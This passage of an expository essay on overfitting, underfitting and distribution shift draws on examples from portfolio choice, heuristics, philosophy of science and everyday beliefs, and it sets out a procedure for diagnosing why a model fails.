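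Much of the knowledge in Dawes's equal-weight models is therefore in the choice of inputs and signs, which he leaves to experts. His random models, whose inputs and signs were chosen the same way, did about as well as the models of the judges, so there is little evidence that the judges knew much about the weights beyond their signs. A faulty learning system with random weights would have random signs too, so its correlation with the outcome would be zero on average.

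### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

An investor can divide money equally among N assets, a rule known as 1/N, or try to calculate the best division. The standard method, developed by the economist Harry Markowitz, looks for the best balance of return and risk, using the expected return of each asset and how the returns vary together. With 25 assets, the investor must estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances.

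DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 methods of this kind on seven data sets. Each month, they fitted the methods to past returns, usually from the previous 120 months, and recorded each portfolio's return in the following month. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. None of the methods was consistently better than 1/N.

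The working paper *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) shows how much of optimising's apparent advantage came from overfitting. For portfolios of US industry sectors, Markowitz's method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when fitted and judged on the same data, but only 0.08 on later months. The ratio for 1/N was 0.19 in both cases, because the rule uses no data.

"Optimal Versus Naive Diversification" shows how a small error in an estimated return can produce a very large error in a portfolio. In its example, two assets have the same true expected return of 8%, the same volatility and a correlation of 0.99, so the best portfolio holds half of each. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, mean-variance optimization recommends putting 635% of the money into it, financed by a 535% short position in the other.

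DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months, or 500 years, with 50. These figures depend heavily on how close 1/N already is to the best possible portfolio. In *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, Yuan and Zhou (2024) derive a formula that gives 3,205 months for 25 assets if 1/N achieves 85% of the best possible Sharpe ratio, and about 430 months if it achieves only half. They also prove that 1/N approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows, provided that a single common factor drives all returns and the remaining risks average out.

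Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023. Again no method beat 1/N on every data set, but more methods than before beat it on some. After trading costs, Markowitz's method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on one set of 24 portfolios, compared with 0.19 for 1/N, but on a set of industry portfolios it had 0.06, compared with 0.22 for 1/N.

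Another reply is that the 120-month window is too short. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes Kritzman, Page and Turkington, who argued in 2010 that short histories give implausible forecasts. In February 2009, an investor relying on the previous five years would have expected US shares to lose 5.66% a year and bonds to gain about 3%, and so would have had no reason to hold shares. Kritzman and colleagues report that optimised portfolios beat 1/N when the expected returns came from longer histories, and even when the researchers simply made up plausible returns. The result with longer histories favours fitting to more data, while the result with made-up returns favours a different kind of unfitted model, a theory with assumed parameters.

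### Simple rules in 20 studies

Gigerenzer and Brighton noticed that the early comparisons of equal weights with regression had tested only regression on new cases. This matters little if the signs of the weights came from prior knowledge, as Dawes's did, but it would matter if the analyst had chosen them from the same data.

Gigerenzer and Brighton describe 20 later studies that corrected the imbalance. The tasks were comparisons, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression matched the training data better than tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option. On new cases, tallying was right 69% of the time on average and regression 68%. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite earlier work which found that tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and the cues are correlated with one another, but they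 do not conclude that it is better in general.

A rule called take-the-best did better than both, at 71%. To judge which of two cities is larger, it goes through a list of yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, and decides by the first cue on which the cities differ. It ignores most of the information, but it is still fitted, because it uses the training data to put the most reliable cues first. Its success is therefore evidence for simple fitted models with low variance. Tallying can also be fitted, and *Robust priors for regularized regression* fits both rules to training data before using them.

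### Combining a guess with a fit

An analyst can combine a guess with a fit. Suppose the analyst in the ten-input example guesses 0.25 for every coefficient, which is too low. The guessed model's expected error is 1.39, compared with 1.5 for the fitted model. Averaging each guess with the fitted coefficient reduces the expected error to 1.22, because the average has only half of the guess's bias and half of the fit's random error.

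Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, use this as the basis for a general reply to the case for simple rules. In Bayesian regression, the analyst starts with a belief about the coefficients, called a prior, and revises it using the data. Parpart and colleagues prove that Bayesian regression reduces to tallying or take-the-best when the prior is infinitely strong. Ordinary regression corresponds to a prior with no strength, and models with priors of intermediate strength predicted better than those at either extreme. They conclude that it is never optimal to discard information.

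This argument is persuasive if the data come from the same relation and range of inputs that the model will face later. In the running example, averaging "predict x" with the fitted line improves predictions between 0 and 1 but makes them worse between 1 and 2. The analyst also has to decide how much weight to give the prior, which is hard with little data.

Mixing fitted and unfitted weights has had some success in finance. Yuan and Zhou found that combining 1/N with fitted portfolios beats 1/N when there are few assets relative to the number of months, but not when there are many. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined 13 forecasts of how much US shares would outperform Treasury bills, using data to choose a blend of equal and fitted weights. For forecasts one month ahead, the best blend was often close to equal weights, and it beat both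 equal and fitted weights in cases where each did worse than the historical average. For forecasts 12 and 24 months ahead, fitted weights did best. Each of the 13 forecasts came from its own regression, so only the equal weights were unfitted.

Feng and colleagues also give an exact condition for equal weights to be optimal. Equal weights are best if the variance of a forecast's errors plus the sum of their covariances with all the other forecasts' errors is the same for every forecast.

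### Fitting by choosing among rules

A rule with no adjustable numbers can still be fitted if somebody chose it because it had predicted well on past data. Dawes's article contains one rule chosen that way and one that was not. Dawes thought of the second when someone in a bar asked whether such a model could predict how well a couple got on. It subtracts the rate of arguments from the rate of lovemaking, and Dawes chose it before looking at the data used to test it, which a colleague had collected on 42 couples. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, but only two of the 30 happy ones did.

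The other example is in a footnote on predicting bankruptcy. Loan officers had classified 74% of 60 firms correctly, and linear models about 78%. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone gets 80% right, but he doesn't say whether anyone had picked this ratio beforehand. If five ratios were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 81% on 60 firms by luck. Many algorithms pick the best of several components and then test it as if it had been the only candidate, and Cohen and Jensen (1997), in *Overfitting Explained*, trace overfitting in general to this mistake.

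The same problem affects the search for strategies that beat 1/N. Hsu, Han and colleagues examined nearly 2,000 strategies in *Asset allocation strategies, data snooping, and the 1/N rule* (2018). Some beat 1/N in ordinary tests, but few or none did after a correction for the number of strategies tried. With 240 months of returns, chance typically moves a monthly Sharpe ratio by about 0.065. If 2,000 strategies had independent luck, the luckiest would have a Sharpe ratio about 0.22 too high, more than the ratio of 1/N itself in the sector data. Real strategies resemble one another, so the true effect would be smaller.

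The same caution applies to newer comparisons. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 fitted combinations of method and objective beat 1/N between November 2023 and April 2024, and 10 of 15 did over a longer period. Six months is a short test, and the count does not show whether an investor could have picked the combinations that beat 1/N in advance.

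A rule that was never formally fitted can also be the result of a search. The managers who chose nine months had presumably watched many customers leave, so their rule may be based partly on data that nobody recorded. The rule was not fitted to the new data in the study, so comparing it with the statistical model is fair, but it is not an example of success without experience. Even 1/N leaves a choice open. Collins asks whether N is two or five for an investor with two bonds and three shares. An investor who tries both and keeps the one with the better record has fitted the rule to data.

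Testing on returns that don't yet exist prevents this kind of selection. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, describe a contest in which teams submitted forecasts and portfolios for 100 assets every four weeks for almost a year. The teams found it very hard to beat the market consistently. But choosing a strategy because it won a live contest is still a form of selection. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) shows that a team with no ability to earn better returns could improve its chance of finishing first by choosing its portfolio according to the team's current rank.

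## The same distinctions applied to theories and beliefs

Scientific theories and everyday beliefs also lead people to expect some things and not others, so they are models in the sense used here. But hardly anyone writes down their parameters, the cases that shaped them or the loss that would measure their errors. The statistical terms carry over best to theories with numbers that people have to set by measurement. The wave theory of light, for example, leaves the wavelength of each colour open. When light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits, it forms bright and dark bands, and a physicist can calculate the wavelength from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the philosopher John Worrall's view that the bands support the theory with this wavelength only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave, because the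 physicist has used them to fit a parameter. A one-slit experiment can then test the theory using the same wavelength.

### Why simpler theories can predict better

Scientists tend to prefer simple theories, although the world may be complicated. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, justify the preference by the risk of overfitting. They rely on a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. Suppose a family of curves M has k adjustable parameters, and L(M) is the curve in the family that fits the data best. The predictive accuracy of M is the average log-probability that a curve chosen in this way gives to a new data set from the same source. Akaike showed that an unbiased estimate of it is

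log Pr(data | L(M)) − k.

The penalty of k matches the result for least squares. If the noise is normal with a known variance s, the log-probability of the data is a constant minus the total squared error divided by 2s. As the section on overfitting showed, that total is on average 2ks higher on fresh outcomes than on the training data, so the log-probability is on average 2ks/2s = k lower.

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and one theory has eight more parameters than another. If the extra parameters capture nothing real, they still lower the total squared error by 8 on average. Akaike's criterion selects the larger theory only if it lowers the error by more than 16, which happens by chance about 4% of the time. So the data can support the simpler theory without any assumption that nature is simple.

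The theorem assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old, and that the sample is large enough for the errors in the estimated parameters to be roughly normal. The first assumption matters more here. If the rule in the running example changes from x² to x² + 1, Akaike's criterion will still select the old quadratic and will badly overestimate its accuracy. An economist who picks the simplest adequate theory of inflation from one decade's data needs a separate reason to expect the next decade to be similar.

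Counting parameters is also a crude way to measure simplicity. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, points out that a sine wave has three parameters and a cubic curve has four, yet a wave with a high enough frequency can match many kinds of data that show no sign of a wave. Someone who only counted parameters would choose the wave. The theorem doesn't support that choice, because its large-sample assumption fails for a curve this sensitive to its frequency. Williamson still treats the count as a useful rule of thumb. His deeper concern is that theorists who allow themselves enough options to match any data will get no warning when some of the data are wrong.

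Another objection is that predicting well and being true are different goals. When Akaike's criterion is used to choose between the true family and one with a single superfluous parameter, it selects the larger family about 16% of the time, however large the sample. With little data, it may also drop a real but weak influence, because estimating the influence would add more error than ignoring it. Dropping it helps a forecaster but can mislead a scientist who wants to know whether the influence exists.

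### When a successful prediction counts for more

Many people think a theory deserves more credit for predicting a fact than for accommodating one, which means fitting a fact that its author used in building it. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference to overfitting. They imagine two scientists, Annie Accommodator and Penny Predictor. Annie sees all the data before she proposes a theory. Penny proposes hers after seeing only the first part, and it then predicts the second part accurately. If we know neither the theories nor how the two scientists built them, the argument for trusting Penny's theory more runs roughly as follows:

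1. Data contain noise, so a theory that fits them too closely will tend to predict new data worse than one that gives up some fit for simplicity.
2. Penny's success with the second part is more likely if she struck a good balance on the first part than if she overfitted it.
3. Annie's theory also fits the second part, but it would do so even if she had overfitted all the data. Her success is therefore little evidence of a good balance.
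4. Nothing else we know favours Annie's theory.

So Penny's theory is more likely to have struck a good balance, and therefore to predict well in future. Suppose half of all scientists guard against overfitting, and their theories have an 80% chance of predicting the second part of the data well, compared with 20% for other scientists' theories. Penny's success then raises the probability that she guarded against overfitting from 50% to 80%. Suppose also that, among scientists who have seen all the data, those who guard against overfitting have a 90% chance of fitting the second part closely, and the others have a 100% chance. Annie's close fit then lowers the probability that she guarded against overfitting from 50% to 47%.

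The fourth premise often fails. If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, its future accuracy can't depend on who proposed it. If we know both theories and can calculate their Akaike scores, we can compare the scores directly. Annie also used more data. With three parameters and a noise variance of 1, a theory fitted to 10 cases has an expected error of 1.3 on new outcomes, compared with 1.15 for one fitted to 20. So if we knew that both scientists had been equally careful, we would expect Annie's theory to predict better, unless Penny refitted hers to all the data. Hitchcock and Sober do not say how often real science resembles the case that favours Penny.

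Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, makes a different point in Annie's favour. A scientist who has already published a prediction has a motive to falsify data so that the prediction appears to come true. Data that existed before the theory are less open to this suspicion. Dellsén gives the example of climate models that researchers adjust to existing records, and accepts that prediction can have its own advantages.

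Hitchcock and Sober agree that accommodation is often harmless. In one of their examples, Marsha measures the width of her desk, reads 150 centimetres, and concludes that the true width is between 149 and 151 centimetres. Nobody would trust her more if she had guessed the width first. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, reply that such examples show how narrow the argument is. A desk has a stable width behind the noisy measurements, and finding it is very different from explaining why something happens. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that the commitments a broad theory leaves open, such as the details of a sun-centred astronomy, work like adjustable parameters. The comparison seems right as a warning against too much freedom, but nobody knows how to count such commitments, so Akaike's exact penalty no longer applies.

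Some bad accommodations are not overfitting. Chemists once thought that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gained weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. The gain in weight was a real regularity, so they were not fitting noise. They erred by explaining it with an assumption that contradicted most of what they knew about matter.

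Williamson applies the idea of overfitting to philosophy itself, where people's judgements about imagined cases serve as data. Williamson argues that some of these judgements are wrong because they come from unreliable rules of thumb that all humans share, and that philosophers who complicate their theories to match every judgement are overfitting. But because the errors are shared, a theory that matches them will also match the next person's judgements, so it need not lose accuracy on fresh data from the same source. The problem is closer to a faulty label, which a model can predict very well while being wrong about what the label stands for.

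### Four everyday beliefs

Suppose someone believes that a power company staged a blackout. They say that a van parked nearby was a lookout, an engineer's holiday was an alibi, and a misprint in the official report was a signal. Any ordinary day would supply as many oddities. The believer overfits by giving each oddity its own explanation, much as a polynomial with 20 coefficients can pass through 20 points, and by adding to the story when new documents contradict it. Williamson notes that conspiracy theories quickly grow more complex because more and more people, with different motives, must have joined in to keep the secret, but admits that it is "a stretch" to measure this complexity by counting parameters.

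The rival reading is that the believer never fitted the central claim to any evidence. The believer may have started with "the company did it" and would have kept believing it whatever the facts were. Karl Popper similarly criticised Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis as theories that could explain any conceivable event and so could never be shown to be wrong. The two readings can apply to different parts of the same belief. The details about the van and the misprint are overfitted, but the central claim is unfitted if no evidence could have changed it.

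A stereotype is usually closer to underfitting. Suppose a manager assumes that applicants over 60 are bad with computers, and ignores the programming jobs on their CVs. Suppose also that computer skill has a variance of 1 within each of two equally large age groups, and that the group averages differ by 0.2. Even if the manager knows both averages exactly, age accounts for only 1% of the variation in skill. If the CV accounts for half of the variation within each group, using it as well would cut the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5. The manager could have learned this pattern from the CVs, but seeing more applicants won't help anyone who looks only at age. *Preferring Simplicity*, a paper on why people favour simple theories, notes that they sometimes accept a less accurate explanation because it is simpler.

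But the manager may have formed the belief after two bad hires, which would be overfitting to a tiny sample. An average based on two people is typically off by about 0.7, more than three times the real difference between the groups. Meeting more older applicants could correct the error. The manager could also be making both mistakes at once, by getting the group's average wrong and ignoring the differences within it.

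A father tells his daughter to look for work by visiting offices with a printed CV. Thirty years ago this worked for him and for most people he knew, but employers now take applications online and turn visitors away. This is concept drift, because the same action now has a different result. The advice was sound when he learned it, and simplifying it now would not help.

The father's mistake could have two other explanations. Perhaps small shops still hire people who walk in, but the daughter is applying to large firms that never hired this way. Then only the mix of employers has changed, which is covariate shift. Or the advice may never have been sound. If the father got his first job by luck and heard mainly from friends who had also succeeded, he overfitted to a small and selective sample. Diagnosing drift requires evidence that the advice once worked for people in general, which few families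 have.

Finally, suppose a man has a detailed theory about how to get babies to sleep, but has never compared it with what any baby did. His theory is unfitted, and its errors come from its assumptions. It could still be right, since simple unfitted rules sometimes predict better than fitted ones, but he has no good reason to be confident in it.

He might answer that the theory comes from what he knows about sleep in adults. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that a hypothesis proposed before the evidence usually has some basis in earlier knowledge, and that its strength comes from this basis rather than from its timing. If the man's theory rests on experience with adults, it was fitted to a different task, and babies may fall outside the range of that experience.

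### A good record from a source that changed

A Ponzi scheme is a fraud that pays early investors with money from later ones. The payments are real, so an investor who looks only at the record sees good evidence that the payments will continue. Suppose a scheme promises 10% a year, earns nothing, and pays the interest out of new deposits. Each year's new deposits must equal at least 10% of the total so far, so total deposits must double about every seven years. When too few new investors join, the payments stop. Bernie Madoff ran his scheme for well over a decade, through good and bad markets, until the financial crisis of 2008, when clients asked for more money than he had.

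An investor who trusted such a record had not necessarily overfitted. The pattern was simple, and anyone who predicted each month from earlier ones would have been right for years. Success like Penny's is evidence against overfitting but not against a change in the source. The collapse looks like concept drift to someone who recorded only the payments. Someone who also recorded new deposits would see that the scheme had followed the same rule throughout, paying out as long as enough new money came in.

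The record was also underspecified. Regular payments fit both a profitable business and a fraud, and the company's accounts could have settled which it was, but more payments would not have. Mismeasurement is a better diagnosis for clients who left their money with Madoff and saw only account statements, because the profits on those statements did not exist.

### Where the comparison breaks down

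People often keep a belief because they want it to be true. This motivated reasoning differs from overfitting, though both can produce elaborate stories that match the known facts. Overfitting comes from random noise, which favours no conclusion and tends to average out as the sample grows, whereas a wish biases every judgement in the same direction. Suppose half of all reports support a claim and half contradict it, and a believer gives the contrary ones half weight. The claim will seem to have two thirds of the evidence behind it, whether there are 100 reports or 10,000.

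A simpler theory would not fix this either, because the wished-for conclusion may itself be very simple. Asking for predictions in advance can help, because nobody can adjust a prediction to an outcome that hasn't happened yet, but a motivated believer can still explain away a failed prediction. The philosopher Eric Barnes, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that social pressure may have led someone to endorse a theory whatever its merits, which is a related reason to distrust accommodation.

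People also hold beliefs for purposes other than prediction. Believing that the chance of recovery is 90% when it is really 60% may help a patient persist with a painful treatment. Someone whose friends all accept the blackout theory loses little by being wrong about a power company, but might lose the friends by disagreeing. Both beliefs are inaccurate, but neither person is trying only to minimise prediction error, so better data may not change their minds.

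## How to tell the causes apart, and what a wrong diagnosis costs

Statistical models that fail for different reasons need different remedies, just as the father with outdated job advice needs newer information and the manager who looks only at applicants' ages needs to read their CVs. Calling every failure "overfitting" hides these differences, and a remedy for one cause can make another worse. A drop in a model's score does not show which cause is responsible.

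### Remedies that help, waste effort or do harm

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineers, Ng (2022) imagines a team that wants a program to recognise cats with an error of 5%. If the program gets 15% of its training images and 16% of fresh images wrong, collecting more images is probably a waste of time, because the program does badly even on images it has already seen. The team should instead try something like a larger model. If the two errors are 1% and 11%, the program has overfitted, and more images would probably help.

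Ng's Stanford lecture slides list eight changes to a classifier and match each with the one problem it fixes. For example, using fewer input features reduces overfitting, and using more reduces underfitting. Running gradient descent for longer helps only if it stopped before reaching the best fit.

A penalty on complexity reduces overfitting but makes underfitting worse. Extra data can also do harm. In another of Ng's examples, someone predicts house prices in New York from the size of the house and considers adding sales from Detroit. If a house of a certain size costs $1 million in New York and $200,000 in Detroit, a model fitted to equal numbers from both cities would predict $600,000, which is wrong in both. Photographs from the internet, by contrast, usually help a program recognise cats in photographs from phones, because the right answer doesn't depend on where a photograph came from.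 An engineer who mistakes concept drift for overfitting and adds more old cases creates the same problem as adding the Detroit sales, because the right answer for the same input has changed since the old cases were collected.

### One score, several possible causes

Suppose two cat recognisers each get 1% of their training images and 10% of users' photographs wrong. On fresh images from the training source, the first gets 9.5% wrong and the second 1.5%. The first has overfitted badly. The second has hardly overfitted, and fails because users' photographs differ from the training images. Anyone who compared only training error with the error on users' photographs would think the two had the same problem.

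Schmidt gives three possible explanations for a large gap between training error and error on held-out data: an unlucky held-out sample, overfitting, or held-out data from a different distribution. A large sample can rule out bad luck. If a model's training error is within 2.5 points of its error on the training distribution P, the probability of a gap above 5 points on 10,000 held-out cases from P is at most about 7 in a million. But the size of the gap doesn't show whether the cause is overfitting or a different distribution. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that test error minus training error is only a proxy for the generalisation gap, and can hide noise in the test set, reuse of data and distribution shift.

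A shift does not always lower the score. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared validation and test accuracy on eight tasks whose inputs had all shifted, and accuracy rose on six. The largest rise, 63 points, was on a task that the paper classed as also having concept shift. Accuracy can rise this way when the later data contain more of the most common classes.

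*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* shows the causes changing while the error stays high. It studies networks that learn from several sources, such as hospitals, and must then work on new ones. Each network has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, which turns the numbers into a label. The paper measures four errors:

1. the network's error on the training sources;
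2. the error on the new sources after refitting the final classifier to them;
3. the error on the new sources of a final classifier fitted to the training and new sources together;
4. the error on the new sources of the network as trained.

The error on the training sources is the paper's measure of underfitting. Subtracting each error from the next gives three more parts. "Test set inseparability" means that the features do not separate the classes in the new sources. "Training-test misalignment" means that they do, but no single final classifier works for old and new sources alike. "Classifier non-invariance" means that such a classifier exists but training settled on another one. If the four errors were 2%, 5%, 9% and 30%, the parts would be 2, 3, 4 and 21 points. (The paper's equation (1) labels both of the first two parts "training set underfitting", but the second is test set inseparability.)

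One experiment used images of handwritten digits whose colour indicated the digit, but each source used different colours. Training penalised features that revealed which source an image came from. The error on new sources stayed above 70% throughout. Underfitting was large at first because the network had not yet learned the training sources, but it shrank during training while the other three parts of the error grew. Someone who watched only the error on new sources would have missed that the network had learned its training data and was now failing for other reasons.

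Dividing the error also suggested a remedy for Camelyon17, the microscope images from several hospitals. For the better models, the largest part of the error arose because the features did not separate cancer from healthy tissue at a new hospital. The researchers therefore used a fixed feature extractor already trained on ImageNet and trained only the final classifier. Error on the test hospital fell from 29% to 8%. This suggests that ordinary training had made the features worse, but the replacement was also a different network and had learned from ImageNet, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

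The method needs labelled cases from the new sources and assumes that each class is equally common everywhere. Its parts can also be unreliable. With the fixed features, the last part was negative because one trained classifier had an error of 9.7% on the validation hospital, while the supposedly best common classifier had 12.3%.

### When causes combine, and when experts speak loosely

Causes often act together, but naming them separately still helps in choosing a remedy. The straight line in the running example fails between 1 and 2 through both underfitting and shift. A squared term would fix it, while more source data or a penalty on its slope would not. Ng gives the example of a cat recogniser with errors of 10% on its training data, 11% on fresh data from the same source and 20% on users' photographs. It suffers from underfitting and a distribution gap, but hardly at all from overfitting,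 which is the cause people would probably name.

Another objection is that experts can use "overfitting" loosely without harm because they know from context what went wrong. Some experts clearly do know. Ben Recht's term "contextual overfitting" names the cause along with the failure. In *Thinking about statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error*, Andrew Gelman replies to a reader that when people fit a model to one data set and use it in another setting, the main concern may be modelling the differences between the two rather than overfitting.

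Other experts use the term "overfitting" less consistently. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli, 2022) defines it as a lack of generalisation. The paper suggests an exercise in which a model does well on a standard test set but may fail on images from the internet, to show that "any model can overfit". Yet its checklist describes a failure on very different data as "not exactly an overfitting problem", which could confuse a student who reads both passages.

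Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli collected mistakes from their students' homework and exams at the University of Groningen. The most common was to diagnose overfitting from the training loss alone, for example because it had reached zero. Some students even took a rising training loss as a sign of overfitting. Others tried to fix overfitting by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, or by changing the split between training and validation data from 80/20 to 70/30. Students also trained models on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and were surprised when the models failed on digits they drew themselves in painting software. These are teaching observations, and the paper does not count how many students made each mistake or test whether clearer terms would prevent them.

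Experts can also trust a standard procedure too much. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, compare errors in psychology and machine learning, and argue that splitting data into training and test sets can give researchers false confidence about unseen data. They urge researchers to diagnose fundamental problems and not only symptoms. None of this shows how often using "overfitting" loosely leads experts to a wrong remedy. Loose use probably does little harm among colleagues who have all seen the errors on training data, fresh source data and target data, but it does more when people use the word instead of measuring those errors.

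### A procedure for finding the cause

The checks below go from cheap to expensive, and each makes the next easier to interpret.

The first step is to check whether the model learned anything and whether the program uses it correctly. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli list coding mistakes that students took for overfitting, such as choosing the wrong loss or preparing new images differently from the training images. In the running example, a program might divide every training input by 10. A quadratic would then learn to multiply the square of the rescaled input by 100, which is exactly right. But if the program doesn't rescale later inputs, the model will predict 25 for an input of 0.5, when the outcome is 0.25. One line of code would fix this error, even though it looks like a severe failure to generalise.

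Training on a handful of cases is a useful check. Ng points out that an algorithm can easily memorise two images, even if their labels are wrong. If a flexible model cannot memorise a handful of cases, the code or the training procedure is probably at fault. It also helps to compare the model with a rule that always predicts the average outcome or the most common class.

The next step is to compare training error with error on fresh source data, and both with the lowest possible error. Suppose a speech recogniser mistranscribes 15% of its training clips and 30% of fresh clips. If people can understand every clip, underfitting and overfitting both need attention. But if 14% of the clips are too noisy for anyone to understand, better fitting could reduce the training error by only about 1 point, and the 15-point gap between training and fresh error is the main problem. Ng suggests using the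 best human performance to estimate the lowest possible error. If an experienced doctor gets 5% of X-rays wrong and a team of doctors gets 2% wrong, the lowest possible error is at most 2%.

A learning curve helps show whether more data would reduce the error enough. The analyst trains the same kind of model on, say, 100, 200, and so on up to 1,000 cases, and plots the training error and the error on fresh cases at each size. Training error usually rises as cases are added, because more cases are harder to memorise, and error on fresh cases usually stays above it. If training error is already higher than the error the team wants, more data of the same kind will almost certainly not be enough. If training error is low and the error on fresh cases is much higher but still falling, more data will probably help.

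The next step is to measure the distribution gap, which requires held-out data from both the source and the target. Ng calls the validation set, which should come from the target, the "dev set", and the held-out source data the "training dev set". Suppose an app's users have uploaded 10,000 photographs, and its developers have 200,000 more from the internet. Ng suggests combining the internet images with 5,000 of the users' photographs, holding out a random part of these 205,000 images as the training dev set, and training on the rest. The other 5,000 users' photographs are for the dev and test sets.

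If the errors are 1% on the training set, 1.5% on the training dev set and 10% on the dev set, the generalisation gap is 0.5 points and the distribution gap is 8.5 points. A training dev set of 1,000 images gives the 1.5% a margin of error of about 0.75 points and uses less than half a percent of the training data.

Ng recommends looking at about 100 errors by hand to find the cause of a distribution gap. The developers of a speech recogniser might find that most errors come from clips with car noise, while most training clips have a quiet background. If the system does well on the few car clips in its training set but badly on the car clips in the training dev set, it has overfitted to the few it was trained on, and more car clips should help.

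Checking a model's errors can also reveal wrong labels, but correcting only those labels makes the model look better than it is. If a model is 98% accurate on 1,000 cases, checking the 20 apparent errors is quick, but corrections there can only raise the score. Some of the 980 apparent successes may also have wrong labels that the model happened to match, and correcting those would lower the score.

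The final check is to refit the same kind of model on some target cases and test it on others. If the error drops to an acceptable level, this kind of model can represent the target relation, and the old parameters were the problem. In the running example, refitting the line between 1 and 2 removes almost all of its error. If refitting does not help, the target may be noisier, lack a necessary input, have faulty labels or need a richer family of models. There may also be too few target cases, so the refitted model overfits.

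Refitting does not show whether the relation has changed, but fitting one flexible model to the source and target cases together can. Suppose the outcome in the source is the square of the input. If the same is true in the target, a single quadratic fits both. If the inputs stay between 0 and 1 and the outcome changes to x² + 1, no function of x fits both. But if the source covers only 0 to 1 and the target only 1 to 2, a curve with a jump at 1 could fit x² below and x² + 1 above. The analyst then cannot tell whether the relation changed or had always been different above 1.

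The table assumes that the analyst has already ruled out the faults in the rows above.

| Cause | Typical symptom | Decisive test | Fitting remedy | Remedy that wastes effort or harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfitted model or faulty code | Predictions no better than a constant, or absurd on familiar inputs | Train on a handful of cases, and check that changing their outcomes changes the predictions | Repair the code, or obtain outcomes to fit | A stronger penalty, more data |
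| Faulty measurement | Score changes with the test used | Score the model on untouched cases with checked labels | Repair the test | Changing the model |
| Underfitting | Training error well above the achievable error | See whether a richer family, another input or longer training lowers the error on fresh source data | Whichever of these worked | More cases of the same kind, a stronger penalty |
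| Overfitting | Error on fresh source data well above training error | See whether more source data or a stronger penalty lowers the error on fresh source data | Whichever of these worked | A weaker penalty, longer training |
| Covariate shift among familiar inputs | Hard cases have become more common | Reweight held-out source cases to match the target's inputs, and see whether the error matches too | Reweight the training data, or use a richer family | More data in the old proportions |
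| Concept drift | Familiar inputs have new outcomes | Compare old and new outcomes for the same inputs | New outcomes, or a missing input | More old data |
| Inputs outside the source | Errors concentrate on unfamiliar cases | Compare errors on familiar and unfamiliar target cases | Collect such cases, build in knowledge, or decline to answer | Reweighting the old data |
| Underspecification | Models that do equally well on the source disagree on the target | Test on cases that separate the possible cues, such as a cow on sand | Add such cases to the training data | Choosing the model with the best source score |

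### Dividing the distribution gap with DISDE

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method called "distribution shift decomposition" (DISDE), which divides the distribution gap by type of shift. It needs held-out source cases and enough labelled target cases to measure the model's error, but it doesn't need enough to train a new model.

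One can compare the old and new relations only for inputs that occur in both distributions. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, whose density at each input is proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the source and target densities. The shared density is high only where both p and q are high. In the following invented example, a model predicts whether people have jobs, and the relation has changed only for old people.

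| Age group | Share of source | Share of target | Share of shared distribution | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 10% | 27% | 5% | 5% |
| Middle-aged | 30% | 30% | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| Old | 10% | 60% | 27% | 20% | 30% |

The calculation has five steps:

1. Measure the model's average error in the source and in the target. Here they are 8% and 21.5%.
2. Train a second classifier to estimate, from the inputs alone, whether a case came from the source or the target. With equal numbers of each, an old person has a 6/7 probability of coming from the target, and a young person 1/7.
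3. Weight each source case by its probability of coming from the target, and each target case by its probability of coming from the source. Both samples then have the age mix of the shared distribution.
4. Calculate the model's error in each weighted sample. It is 11.3% with source outcomes and 14% with target outcomes.
5. Subtract each of the four errors, 8%, 11.3%, 14% and 21.5%, from the next.

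The increase from 8% to 11.3% comes from inputs that are familiar but harder. If it is large, reweighting the source data may help. The increase from 11.3% to 14% comes from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, which may require collecting new outcomes or adding a missing input. The increase from 14% to 21.5% comes from inputs that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source. The usual remedy is to collect more of these inputs.

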